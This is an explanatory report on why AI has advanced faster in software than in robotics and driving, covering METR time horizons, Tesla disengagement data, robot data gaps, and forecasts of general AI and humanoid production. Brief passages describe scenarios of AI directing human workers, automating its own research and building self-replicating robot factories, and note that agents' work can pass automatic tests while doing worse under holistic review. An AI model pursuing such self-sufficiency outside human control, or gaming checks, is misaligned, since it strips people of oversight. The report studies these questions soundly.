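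Lee expects that once a humanoid has all the necessary abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap and reliable ones. Cotra asks whether one could extrapolate from production doubling every year. If 50,000 robots were made in 2026, the total made would pass 100 million in 2036. But this assumes the robots last. If each one worked for only a week, about a fiftieth of a year's output would be working at any time, and it would take almost seven more years of doubling to have 100 million in use. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but thinks reliability is much harder to predict.

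Lee expects companies to keep using cheaper specialised machines alongside people. A fixed robot may do 90% of a job if someone brings it the parts, so the owner has little reason to buy a humanoid for the rest. The leftover tasks are spread around the world and need people on site, at a mine in Chile for example. Lee therefore thinks that a society run by AI would still need tens of millions of human workers, even if they wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly what the AI told them. Cotra suggests the number could be in the thousands.

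Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the harder physical tasks that remain, rather than a separate machine for each one. She compares this with mental work, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but then one kind of model learned to write essays, answer questions and program at around the same time. She may be right, but robot builders would first have to collect much more data.

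They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge because it is profitable, and that an intelligent enough AI could work out the rest by experiment. *Asterisk*'s interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that a shortage of trained staff already holds back new chip factories. Lee isn't sure that automating routine work would help much, because the scarce workers may be the ones who know how to fix the machines.

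Robots might not be the only way for AI to become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

### What would change their minds?

Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine" because they are the machines that could replace a worker completely. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines still needed people beside them. If humanoids did a growing share of all work, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. He would watch their numbers and abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. If their numbers rose quickly, that would count against his view even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign other machines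 with bigger knobs for them.

Cotra would look for better robot hands and rising production, and she wants to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand today. If Google DeepMind's work on general-purpose robots stagnated over the next few years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer. She also wants someone to map every step in producing AI, from power plants to chips, and track how many people each step needs. She guesses that the current total is tens of millions of people.

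The shipments of 2026 are weak evidence against Lee. Most humanoids go to shows, research and data centres, often with public money, so the number shipped is a poor measure of whether they can replace workers. His test would work better if it counted only robots that customers keep paying for because they do useful work.

Cotra's test doesn't depend on the robots' shape. If specialised machines cut the number of people needed to produce AI from tens of millions to a few thousand, she would count that as great progress toward self-sufficiency, even with hardly any humanoids. General robots would then be needed only for the few jobs left over.

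## Why has AI advanced faster in software than in physical work?

AI systems can now complete programming tasks that take a skilled person hours, while most humanoid robots still load parts more slowly than the workers they are meant to replace. This gap is hard to measure because programs, folded shirts and miles of road are counted in different units. METR, where Cotra works, uses the time a person needs for each task as a common unit.

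### How do time horizons compare across domains?

METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, asked whether other kinds of work showed the same trend. It used existing data from nine benchmarks rather than new experiments. Each benchmark had public scores for many AI systems and some way to estimate how long its tasks take people.

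For most of them it used a formula for the chance *p* that a model succeeds at a task:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(*β* log₂(*t*/*h*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, which is a quarter for a question with four options. The slope *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If guessing is impossible, the horizon is 100 minutes and *β* is 0.6 (the average on METR's own tasks), the model succeeds at 50% of 100-minute tasks, 77% of 25-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

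Only an overall score is available for many benchmarks. For these, METR assumed that *β* was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave results within 25% of the full method's. The estimates of how long tasks take people are rougher. For one set of programming problems, METR's Thomas Kwa relied on how long similar problems had taken him when preparing for job interviews.

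| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

METR left video out of the main comparison because a video's length hardly affected how difficult the questions about it were. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

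The driving figure comes from Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that drives under a person's supervision. Volunteers record each disengagement, when the driver has to take over, and a public website combines their reports. METR converted the average distance between disengagements into hours, assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69). If disengagements happen at a constant rate, the car has a 50% chance of driving for the resulting time without one.

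In July 2025 the website showed about 340 miles between critical disengagements, the ones that matter for safety, according to Fortune (2025). If the car drives equal distances in cities and on highways, 340 miles takes 8.5 hours, so the horizon would be 5.9 hours, longer than the horizons for software at the time. But driving was improving more slowly and had further to go, since a car that needs a person to take over every day or so is useless without a driver.

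Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain, or 3.32 doublings, would take about 5.5 years. At one doubling every four months, it would take 1.1 years. Over 5.5 years at the faster rate, a software horizon would grow 100,000-fold, from 100 minutes to more than 80 years of full-time work. Few people would trust the trend that far, but the calculation shows how quickly different growth rates widen the gap between two domains.

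### Have newer data changed the trend?

AI has improved at software at least as quickly since then. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Measurements of long horizons are already uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

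Tesla's system also seems to have begun improving faster. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, analysed the volunteers' data up to June 2026 and found that the distance between critical disengagements rose from 395 miles in version 13 to about 1,950 in version 14. He fitted a doubling time of 0.97 years, at which a tenfold gain takes 3.2 years instead of 5.5.

This estimate is fragile. Roth fitted six data points and gave each one twice the weight of the one before, so the newest carries about half the total weight. That point covers all of version 14, including an early release that seemed to go 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements because only a few volunteers had driven it. The best-documented single release went 1,051 miles. Roth also found that 76% of testers' records for version 14 contained no critical disengagement, which makes the rate harder to measure.

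*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, finds that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. From January to September 2026, crashes in which airbags deployed rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere compared with a year earlier. People supervise most of these cars, so crashes may have risen partly because drivers pay less attention as the system improves. Tesla's cars have driven too few miles without supervision to show whether this is the cause. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles in September 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), while Waymo drives four times that distance every week.

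Robotics has no comparable series of measurements. The most striking recent result is Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026. The company showed its model one demonstration of each new task, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations, it succeeded in 83%. Earlier robot models often needed tens of thousands of training steps for a new task.

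Generalist AI compares this with GPT-3, which in 2020 could pick up a new language task from a few examples. If the comparison is fair, robotics is about six years behind language but may be starting on a similar path. However, the company chose the tasks itself and describes them as simple and short, and one result isn't enough to judge how fast robots are improving.

### Is the comparison fair to physical work?

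METR's figures for software come from benchmarks, while Tesla's figures for driving come from actual road use. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, so developers can easily train models to do better on them, and METR expects them to be easier than real work in the same field. Part of the gap between software and driving may therefore come from comparing test results with real-world performance.

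Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asks why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. One reason is that an email may depend on context the AI lacks, such as a conversation in a corridor or what its author privately wants. Another is that AI is not reliable enough. A model that succeeded on 50% of hour-long tasks had a time horizon of only about 15 minutes at 80% success and, by a rough extrapolation, less than one minute at 99%. Ho also cites researcher Tamay Besiroglu's warning that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s.

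Kwa replied that he expects more economically realistic tasks to be harder for AI by a constant factor, but expects AI to improve at them at similar rates. If he is right, unrealistic benchmarks explain why AI does less real office work than we would expect from its scores, but not why it has improved more slowly at driving.

### Did evolution make physical skills harder to copy?

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who described his paradox in 1988, attributed it to evolution. Natural selection had improved perception and movement for far longer than abstract reasoning, so engineers had more to reproduce.

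*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a more detailed version of this argument. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, which is too little to specify each connection. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning, while the individual connections form through experience.

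Erdil then compares AI with the brain, which he estimates performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the first billion seconds of life (about 30 years). The largest AI systems already used at least this much computation in training, and much more data than a person ever sees. Since people still do many things better, the brain must have better algorithms for them. He expects to find such algorithms for skills like sight and movement, which are ancient and made a large difference to survival and reproduction, rather than for mathematics, which meets neither condition.

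Erdil suggests that we misjudge how hard tasks are because we compare people with one another. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, so mathematics looks hard, while almost everyone can pick up a cup. But people may be so similar at picking up cups because evolution selected for that skill for so long. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of AI research before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

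Progress since 2024 has followed this order, but most other explanations predict the same order. Evolution could also have found a nearly perfect design for a skill early and then stopped improving it, in which case the skill's age would mean little. Erdil doubts this partly because AI still performs poorly at old skills, but that is what he set out to explain, so the argument is slightly circular.

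The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) reports his view that it reflects the values of AI technologists more than a fact about AI. His own essay, AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that early researchers chose chess and other reasoning problems because they thought these made people unique. The choice of examples matters because other tasks don't fit the paradox. Multiplying small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both.

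The evolutionary argument also fits two physical skills badly. Recognising objects by sight is an ancient ability, yet computers became good at it within a few years once researchers had millions of labelled photographs. Walking evolved long before hands like ours, yet robots can walk and do backflips while still struggling with screws. In both cases, the skill that advanced was the one with plenty of data or a good simulator.

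### How large is the robot data gap?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the shortage of data is the main obstacle. Goldberg (2025) writes in the editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of language and images. The largest set of recordings from teleoperated robots held about one year of data and took almost a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

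He doesn't expect simulation or video to close the gap soon. Simulators work well for flying and walking, but they don't accurately model the friction and tiny changes of shape involved in handling an object, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is very difficult to recover exact finger movements from a flat picture.

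Goldberg favors putting robots to work now, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and recording what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. This keeps the robots profitable while they learn, though sorting packages is much less varied than work in a home.

The essay *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* argues that the data gap is much smaller than it looks. Its target is 2 trillion useful tokens (the small units of data that models learn from), the amount used to train Meta's language model Llama 2. A robot producing ten useful tokens a second would need about 6,300 years of continuous work to reach that target, which the essay raises to 70,000 years to allow for wasted time. Using 1,000 robots cuts this to 70 years, and the essay assumes that simulated data and videos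 of people each cut it by another factor of ten. That leaves 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

Each division by ten depends on a guess. If simulation and video teach a robot much the same things, their benefits won't multiply, and the result is closer to seven years. If neither helps with the hard part, which may be the contact between a gripper and an object, the result is 70 years. The essay acknowledges this uncertainty, and also that 1,000 robots doing the same job would be of little use. A commenter also worried that each type of robot might need its own 2 trillion tokens.

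Data collection is already faster than Goldberg's rate. In November 2025 Generalist AI declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". It had 31 years of recordings at the time and later trained GEN-1 on 57 years' worth. At a steady 10,000 hours a week, reaching 100,000 years of data would still take about 1,700 years, but if the total doubled every year, it would take about 11. So whether the gap closes in a lifetime depends much more on how fast collection grows than on how large the gap is today.

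It also depends on whether robots need that much data. Goldberg's 100,000 years is how much data language models happened to use. A robot model that starts from a web-trained model can already recognize a fridge. Generalist AI found that data quality and variety mattered more than volume.

Whether people or AI models have learned from more data depends on how the data is measured. Scientific American reports that LeCun has said a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models have trained on. Erdil thinks the models have had far more data than a person. Both can be right, because a second of sight contains far more bytes than a second of reading, though most of those bytes repeat what the eye saw a moment earlier.

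Roboticists disagree about how far more data will take them. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate on this question at a conference in May 2025. Russ Tedrake's team had trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples. With more demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers used to code by hand. Aude Billard replied that physical tasks vary without limit and that real data are scarce, so a robot trained on data alone may be brittle. Tedrake argued for the data approach but said that solving robotics might still take decades.

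### Do slow trials, costly failures or poor hardware explain the gap?

A programming model can learn by trial and error because a computer can test each attempt. If a test takes ten seconds and a company runs 1,000 at once, the model gets 8.6 million results a day. A robot that takes a minute to fold a towel, then waits a minute while someone crumples it again, gets 720. The company would need 12,000 robots to match the programming model, and the robots would wear out.

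This explanation overlaps with the shortage of data, since trials produce data, but it leads to a separate prediction. If slow trials are the main problem, a simulator that models touch and friction accurately should make robot hands improve suddenly, even without new recordings of people. Simulation led to roughly this kind of improvement in robot walking.

Failures also matter much less in software, because a failed attempt can be discarded and repeated, whereas a car can't undo a mistake at a junction. If a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct program and a test can identify one, seven independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts are less independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated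 attempts would solve at most about two thirds of the tasks.

The consequences of failure explain why an unreliable AI programmer is useful but an unreliable self-driving car is not. They are also why some roboticists distrust learning by trial and error. In the conference debate, Leslie Kaelbling warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". The consequences of failure do less to explain why Tesla's disengagements fell so slowly, because a disengagement counts as a failure whether or not it would have caused a crash. Caution could still slow learning by limiting where companies let their cars drive and therefore what they can record.

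Hardware is the easiest explanation to test. If a person can do a job by controlling the robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job, so the software must be holding it back. People drive ordinary cars very well, so engines and brakes don't explain why driving software improves slowly, although cameras might. The evidence on robot hands is mixed. In Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, the model did as well as expert operators who were new to the large arms, so better software might not have helped much without better arms or controls.

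The cases discussed so far line up roughly as follows.

| Skill | Ancient in evolution? | Plenty of data or cheap trials? | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | Yes | Fast |
| Recognising objects in pictures | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| Walking | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Fairly fast |
| Driving | Partly | Yes for ordinary driving, no for rare events | Slower |
| Handling objects | Yes | No | Slower |

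The availability of data and trials fits the pattern better than evolutionary age does. The comparison has only five cases, and some entries are debatable, but evidence from computer use also supports it. Clicking the right part of a screen requires vision and aim. In one benchmark, inaccurate clicks appeared in more than 75% of the failures examined, often after the model had made a sound plan. This looks like Moravec's paradox in software. Yet METR found that time horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for programming, and were only about two years behind. Trials on a computer are cheap and need no robot, so perhaps a difficult skill starts lower but improves quickly once a system can practise it.

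The best further evidence would be how robots improve as they gather more data. If they keep improving until they have as much varied experience as language models have had, a shortage of data was probably the main cause of the slower progress in physical work. If they level off well below human skill, even though people can do the same jobs by operating the same robots, Erdil's view that the necessary algorithms are missing becomes the better explanation.

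### Which domains bring in the most money and feedback?

The market for physical work is large. Ho cites an estimate that people could do about 35% of the tasks in the American economy remotely, which leaves nearly twice as many that need someone on site. But a company can earn money only from work its product can already do, and it can sell software to a new customer without manufacturing anything.

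By a rough estimate, chat assistants bring in far more money than robotaxis or humanoid robots. If 500 million people used chat assistants and one in twenty paid $20 a month, they would bring in $6 billion a year, before counting any sales to businesses or programmers. At an assumed $20 a ride, Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would bring in about $520 million a year, and Waymo has to buy, charge and clean the cars. Humanoid makers earned about $440 million worldwide in 2025, by IDC's estimate, partly from governments and research laboratories.

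Investors still put money into robots. Figure's $39 billion valuation was almost 90 times what the whole humanoid industry earned in 2025. Their money can pay for a great deal of research, but only while they remain hopeful. A business with paying customers can also use the revenue from one model to fund the next.

Customers give AI companies feedback as well as money, and the feedback on programming is unusually good. Tests show whether a program does what they check for, and error messages often show where it went wrong. Much of the context for a programming task is already written down in the existing code, whereas the context for an email often isn't written down. Programmers also notice bad answers and correct them. A robot maker learns from its customers too, but only as fast as it can install robots, and a person may have to watch video of a robot's work to judge whether a shelf is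 tidy.

However, a program can pass every automatic test and still be impossible for anyone else to maintain. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Training on work that is easy to check may therefore improve models more at that kind of work than at other work.

### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Coding has another advantage over driving or folding shirts because AI researchers do a lot of it. They write programs to prepare data, train models and analyse the results. An AI system that does this work well helps its developers build a better one, which can then help with the next. A better robot arm doesn't directly help the research that produces robot arms, except where it helps to collect data.

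In principle this feedback could be very strong. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by 20%. The second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7, and the total never exceeds 60 months, however many generations follow. But research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If each generation needs 25% more work than the last, the two effects cancel, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and every generation takes 12 months. AI research accelerates itself only if the time saved outweighs the added work.

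The parts of research that AI can't speed up also limit the gain. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. When coding takes 40% of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research goes only 1.56 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.67. To go much further, AI would have to take over choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next.

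Time horizons are weak evidence that AI can already automate AI research. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR measures their length by how long they take capable people who are new to the project. A researcher who has spent two years on a problem relies on a lot of knowledge that isn't in any instructions. METR also notes that the date when AI automates AI research will depend heavily on the last skills AI masters, which METR's benchmarks may not include.

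Computing power is another possible limit. Ho identifies it as a major source of disagreement, because a researcher with a brilliant assistant still has to wait for large experiments to finish. The recent speed-up in software horizons can't settle how much computing power limits progress. AI assistance may have contributed to the speed-up, but companies also greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning at the same time, and that spending can't keep growing so quickly once it makes up much of their computing budgets.

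Faster AI research would speed up some parts of robotics more than others. If the brain's advantage at physical skills comes from better algorithms, as Erdil thinks, automated researchers might discover similar ones, and robots would need less data. They might also build the accurate simulator that Goldberg considers a grand challenge. But they would still have to check their ideas on real robots, and even very capable researchers couldn't shorten a thousand-hour test of a robot's elbow.

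## When do forecasters expect progress in each domain?

Growth rates measure how quickly a domain is improving, but forecasting a date also requires estimating how good a system has to be and what might delay it. Several groups have asked experts and experienced forecasters for such dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs one of the largest forecasting efforts, a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. FRI also puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first results. FRI asked about general AI in spring 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

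Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, has two well-known questions about general AI and one about cheap robots, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot...*. The research project AI Impacts surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America projection for humanoid robots.

| Domain | Source and date | Question | Median |
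|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Murphy and colleagues, summer 2025 | What share of US ride-hailing trips will cars at Level 4 or above provide? | 7.3% in 2027, 20% in 2030 |
| Household and other general-purpose robots | Metaculus, July 2026 | Will one that learns new tasks from video sell for under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% chance |
| Humanoids, including factory models | Bank of America, March 2026 | How many will makers ship in a year? | 90,000 in 2026, 1.2 million in 2030 (one bank's projection) |
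| Work with people | Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | What share of adults will say they use AI for companionship or emotional support every day? | 15% in 2030, 30% in 2040 |
| General AI, desk work only | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | If most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that happen? | 2050 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | When will someone announce the first such system? | August 2028 |
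| General AI, including a robot task | Metaculus, July 2026 | When will someone announce the first such system? | October 2032 |
| All tasks | AI Impacts, 2023 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2047 |
| All occupations | AI Impacts, 2023 | When will machines be able to take over every occupation? | 2116 |

These forecasts can't be ranked from earliest to latest because only some are dates. The others concern market shares, a price, sales and a habit. None of the questions about driving, robots or companionship covers when a machine could do the whole job of a driver, a mechanic or a carer.

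### How fast will driverless taxis spread?

The driving question is the easiest to check. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. To reach the 7.3% that experts forecast for 2027, their share would have to triple every year for three years. It would then need to grow by about 40% a year to reach 20% in 2030.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, says he assumed that the share would double every year. That gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. His 2030 forecast is close to the experts', but his 2027 forecast is less than a third of theirs.

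So far Mayland's forecast looks more accurate than the experts'. Waymo provided about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024 and now provides over 500,000. If the whole market has stayed the same size, Waymo's share has risen to about 0.9%, almost exactly what yearly doubling would produce. Reaching the experts' figure for 2027 would require another eightfold increase. Waymo may not reach even Mayland's 2.2%, since its rides in California grew by only 50% in the year to September 2026, and new cities would have to make up the difference.

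Mayland also says his forecast could prove wrong if Tesla suddenly turned many existing cars into driverless taxis, or if an accident led regulators to stop expansion. A single year without growth would halve his 2030 figure to 8.6%. He compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because the technology can improve quickly while companies still have to expand city by city and satisfy each regulator.

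Driverless cars could reach 20% of ride-hailing trips while operating only inside mapped service areas with remote staff on call. The forecast is about the spread of Level 4 cars and is very weak evidence of when a car will be able to drive anywhere.

### What do the robot and companionship forecasts measure?

The price condition in the Metaculus robot question is probably easier to meet than the condition that the robot can learn new tasks from video. Metaculus members point out that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030. Even a robot that can learn from video might learn slowly or fail often, so a 74% chance of such a product is compatible with Brooks's view that useful dexterity is more than ten years away.

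The bank's projection of 90,000 humanoids for 2026 already looks too high. Counterpoint's counts add up to about 38,000 shipped in the first nine months, so makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. If the year's total is 60,000 instead, shipments would have to grow by about 110% a year to reach 1.2 million in 2030, compared with about 90% a year from the bank's 90,000.

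Forecasters of employment in manual work also have to consider how many robots can be produced. Commenting on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a forecast of such employment, Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental, slow and expensive, but sees almost unlimited potential once the technology matures. Yann Riviere notes that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots". The bank projects that makers will ship about 2.4 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030. If each did the work of one labourer, they could replace about a third of those jobs. If each worked three shifts a day, there would be just about enough to replace them all, provided that none broke down and all were used for this work.

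The companionship forecast covers the share of adults who say they use AI daily for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. The median expert expects this share to rise from 6% to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. That would be a large social change, but the share measures how many people want AI company rather than how well AI understands them. A forecast of when an AI could run a classroom for a year would be more informative about general intelligence.

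### How can general AI be due in both 2032 and 2050?

FRI's definition of general AI excludes physical work. It requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in each. Running the system must cost at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median year of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance of general AI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. These estimates are approximate because they treat the group's medians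 as one person's forecast.

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median forecast of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Only the second question includes a robot task, but the two also differ in almost every other requirement, so the four-year gap can't be attributed to robotics alone.

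| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test of the type used in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, who can send text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | Average 90% on exam questions in many fields, with at least 75% in each |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
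| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

Both questions require a single system to do everything on the list. The two-hour Turing test may well be a bigger obstacle than the model car. An expert with two hours is far more likely to find inconsistencies than Jones and Bergen's interrogators were in five minutes, and can also send trick images.

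Suppose the long Turing test and the model car task are independent, and each has a 50% chance of being done by 2030 and a 71% chance by late 2032. The chance that both are done by late 2032 is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so the median for the combined question is late 2032, even though the median for each task alone is 2030. Dropping either task would make the median two years earlier, so the model car task alone doesn't cause the delay.

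The dates also include time for someone to build a unified system, test it and announce the results. Models have been able to do some items on the "weakly general" list for years, so part of the wait until 2028 may be for someone to attempt the rest. Metaculus could isolate the effect of robotics by repeating the second question without the model car task, or by asking about that task alone.

The 18-year difference between FRI's 2050 and Metaculus's 2032 reflects FRI's much higher standard for desk work, the later point at which a majority of panelists would agree, and differences between the people who answered. Robots don't explain the difference, because only Metaculus's earlier date requires one.

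### What was wrong with the panel's scenario question?

FRI's first survey also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. They contrasted the low figure for rapid progress with the views of AI company leaders, who predict human-level AI or better between 2026 and 2029.

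Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that panelists could not answer "none of these". A panelist who thought progress might fall short of even the slow scenario still had to assign that probability to one of the three scenarios, presumably the slow one. A forecast that the slow scenario will be the closest match is therefore a weaker claim than a forecast that it will come true.

The other objection was that panelists had predicted how the panel itself would describe the world in 2030, not the probability of each scenario. If an expert were certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and most of the others "moderate", she could answer 23% for "rapid" while believing there was no chance that the panel as a whole would choose it. A blogger called titotal described this mistake in detail, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its forum post.

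These objections matter for the panel's general AI question, which also depends on what panelists will later agree about, although the institute asks for a year there and describes the condition openly. They don't affect the driving forecast, because the share of trips that driverless cars provide doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Why do researchers expect jobs to outlast tasks by 69 years?

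In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when they expected general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the first median, 2061, with the latest, 2047, and discusses whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing general AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The habit can't fully explain the change, because the median was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 24 years away in the 2023 survey. The median was still 2060 in 2022, so nearly all of the change came in the year between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT appeared.

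In 2023 the project asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap makes little sense if taken literally, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that is better and cheaper at all of them could also do the job.

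Physical work can't explain the difference either, since "every task" already includes surgery and plumbing. The wording of the questions probably matters more. Before answering, the researchers who were asked about occupations considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and retail salesperson, which may have reminded them of everything a job involves. Some may also have considered when society would let a machine do the work, although the question was only about whether a machine could do it. If wording caused most of the 69-year difference, that is a good reason not to rely on either date.

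The surveys are more useful where they asked about specific abilities, because we can now compare some of these forecasts with what happened.

| Ability | Median date in the 2016 survey | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not met in ordinary use, though robots fold shirts slowly |
| Translate languages | 2024 | Met for widely used languages |
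| Write a high-school essay | 2026 | Met early, by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Partly met: Aurora began driverless freight runs on chosen Texas routes in 2025 |
| Work in retail | 2031 | Not met |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not met |

Researchers expected a laundry robot four years before an AI that could write essays, but the essay-writing AI came first and the laundry robot has missed its forecast date. The forecast for truck driving was more accurate, at least on roads that the operating company chooses. The retail forecast covers a job that is both social and physical. A chatbot can already answer many of a shopper's questions, but it can't fetch shoes from the stockroom.

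### Will software or robots come first?

Some forecasters expect AI to automate software and AI research first, and the resulting systems to then solve robotics. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and robot factories follow once the systems are far more intelligent than people. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, focuses on the later steps. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which would raise output before there were many good robots. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories, and Davidson and Hadshar think the whole system could copy itself about once a year.

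This view assumes that progress in robotics is slow because people have not yet found the right methods, and that millions of automated researchers would find them, so it doesn't depend on today's robots being good. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, imagine that robots learn to do most manual tasks within a few years. Companies could copy the software at once, but they would still need factories, motors and other parts to build the robots. To estimate how fast production could grow, Denain and Rivière look at how quickly other industries have expanded, how long it takes to build a factory, and the supply of components.

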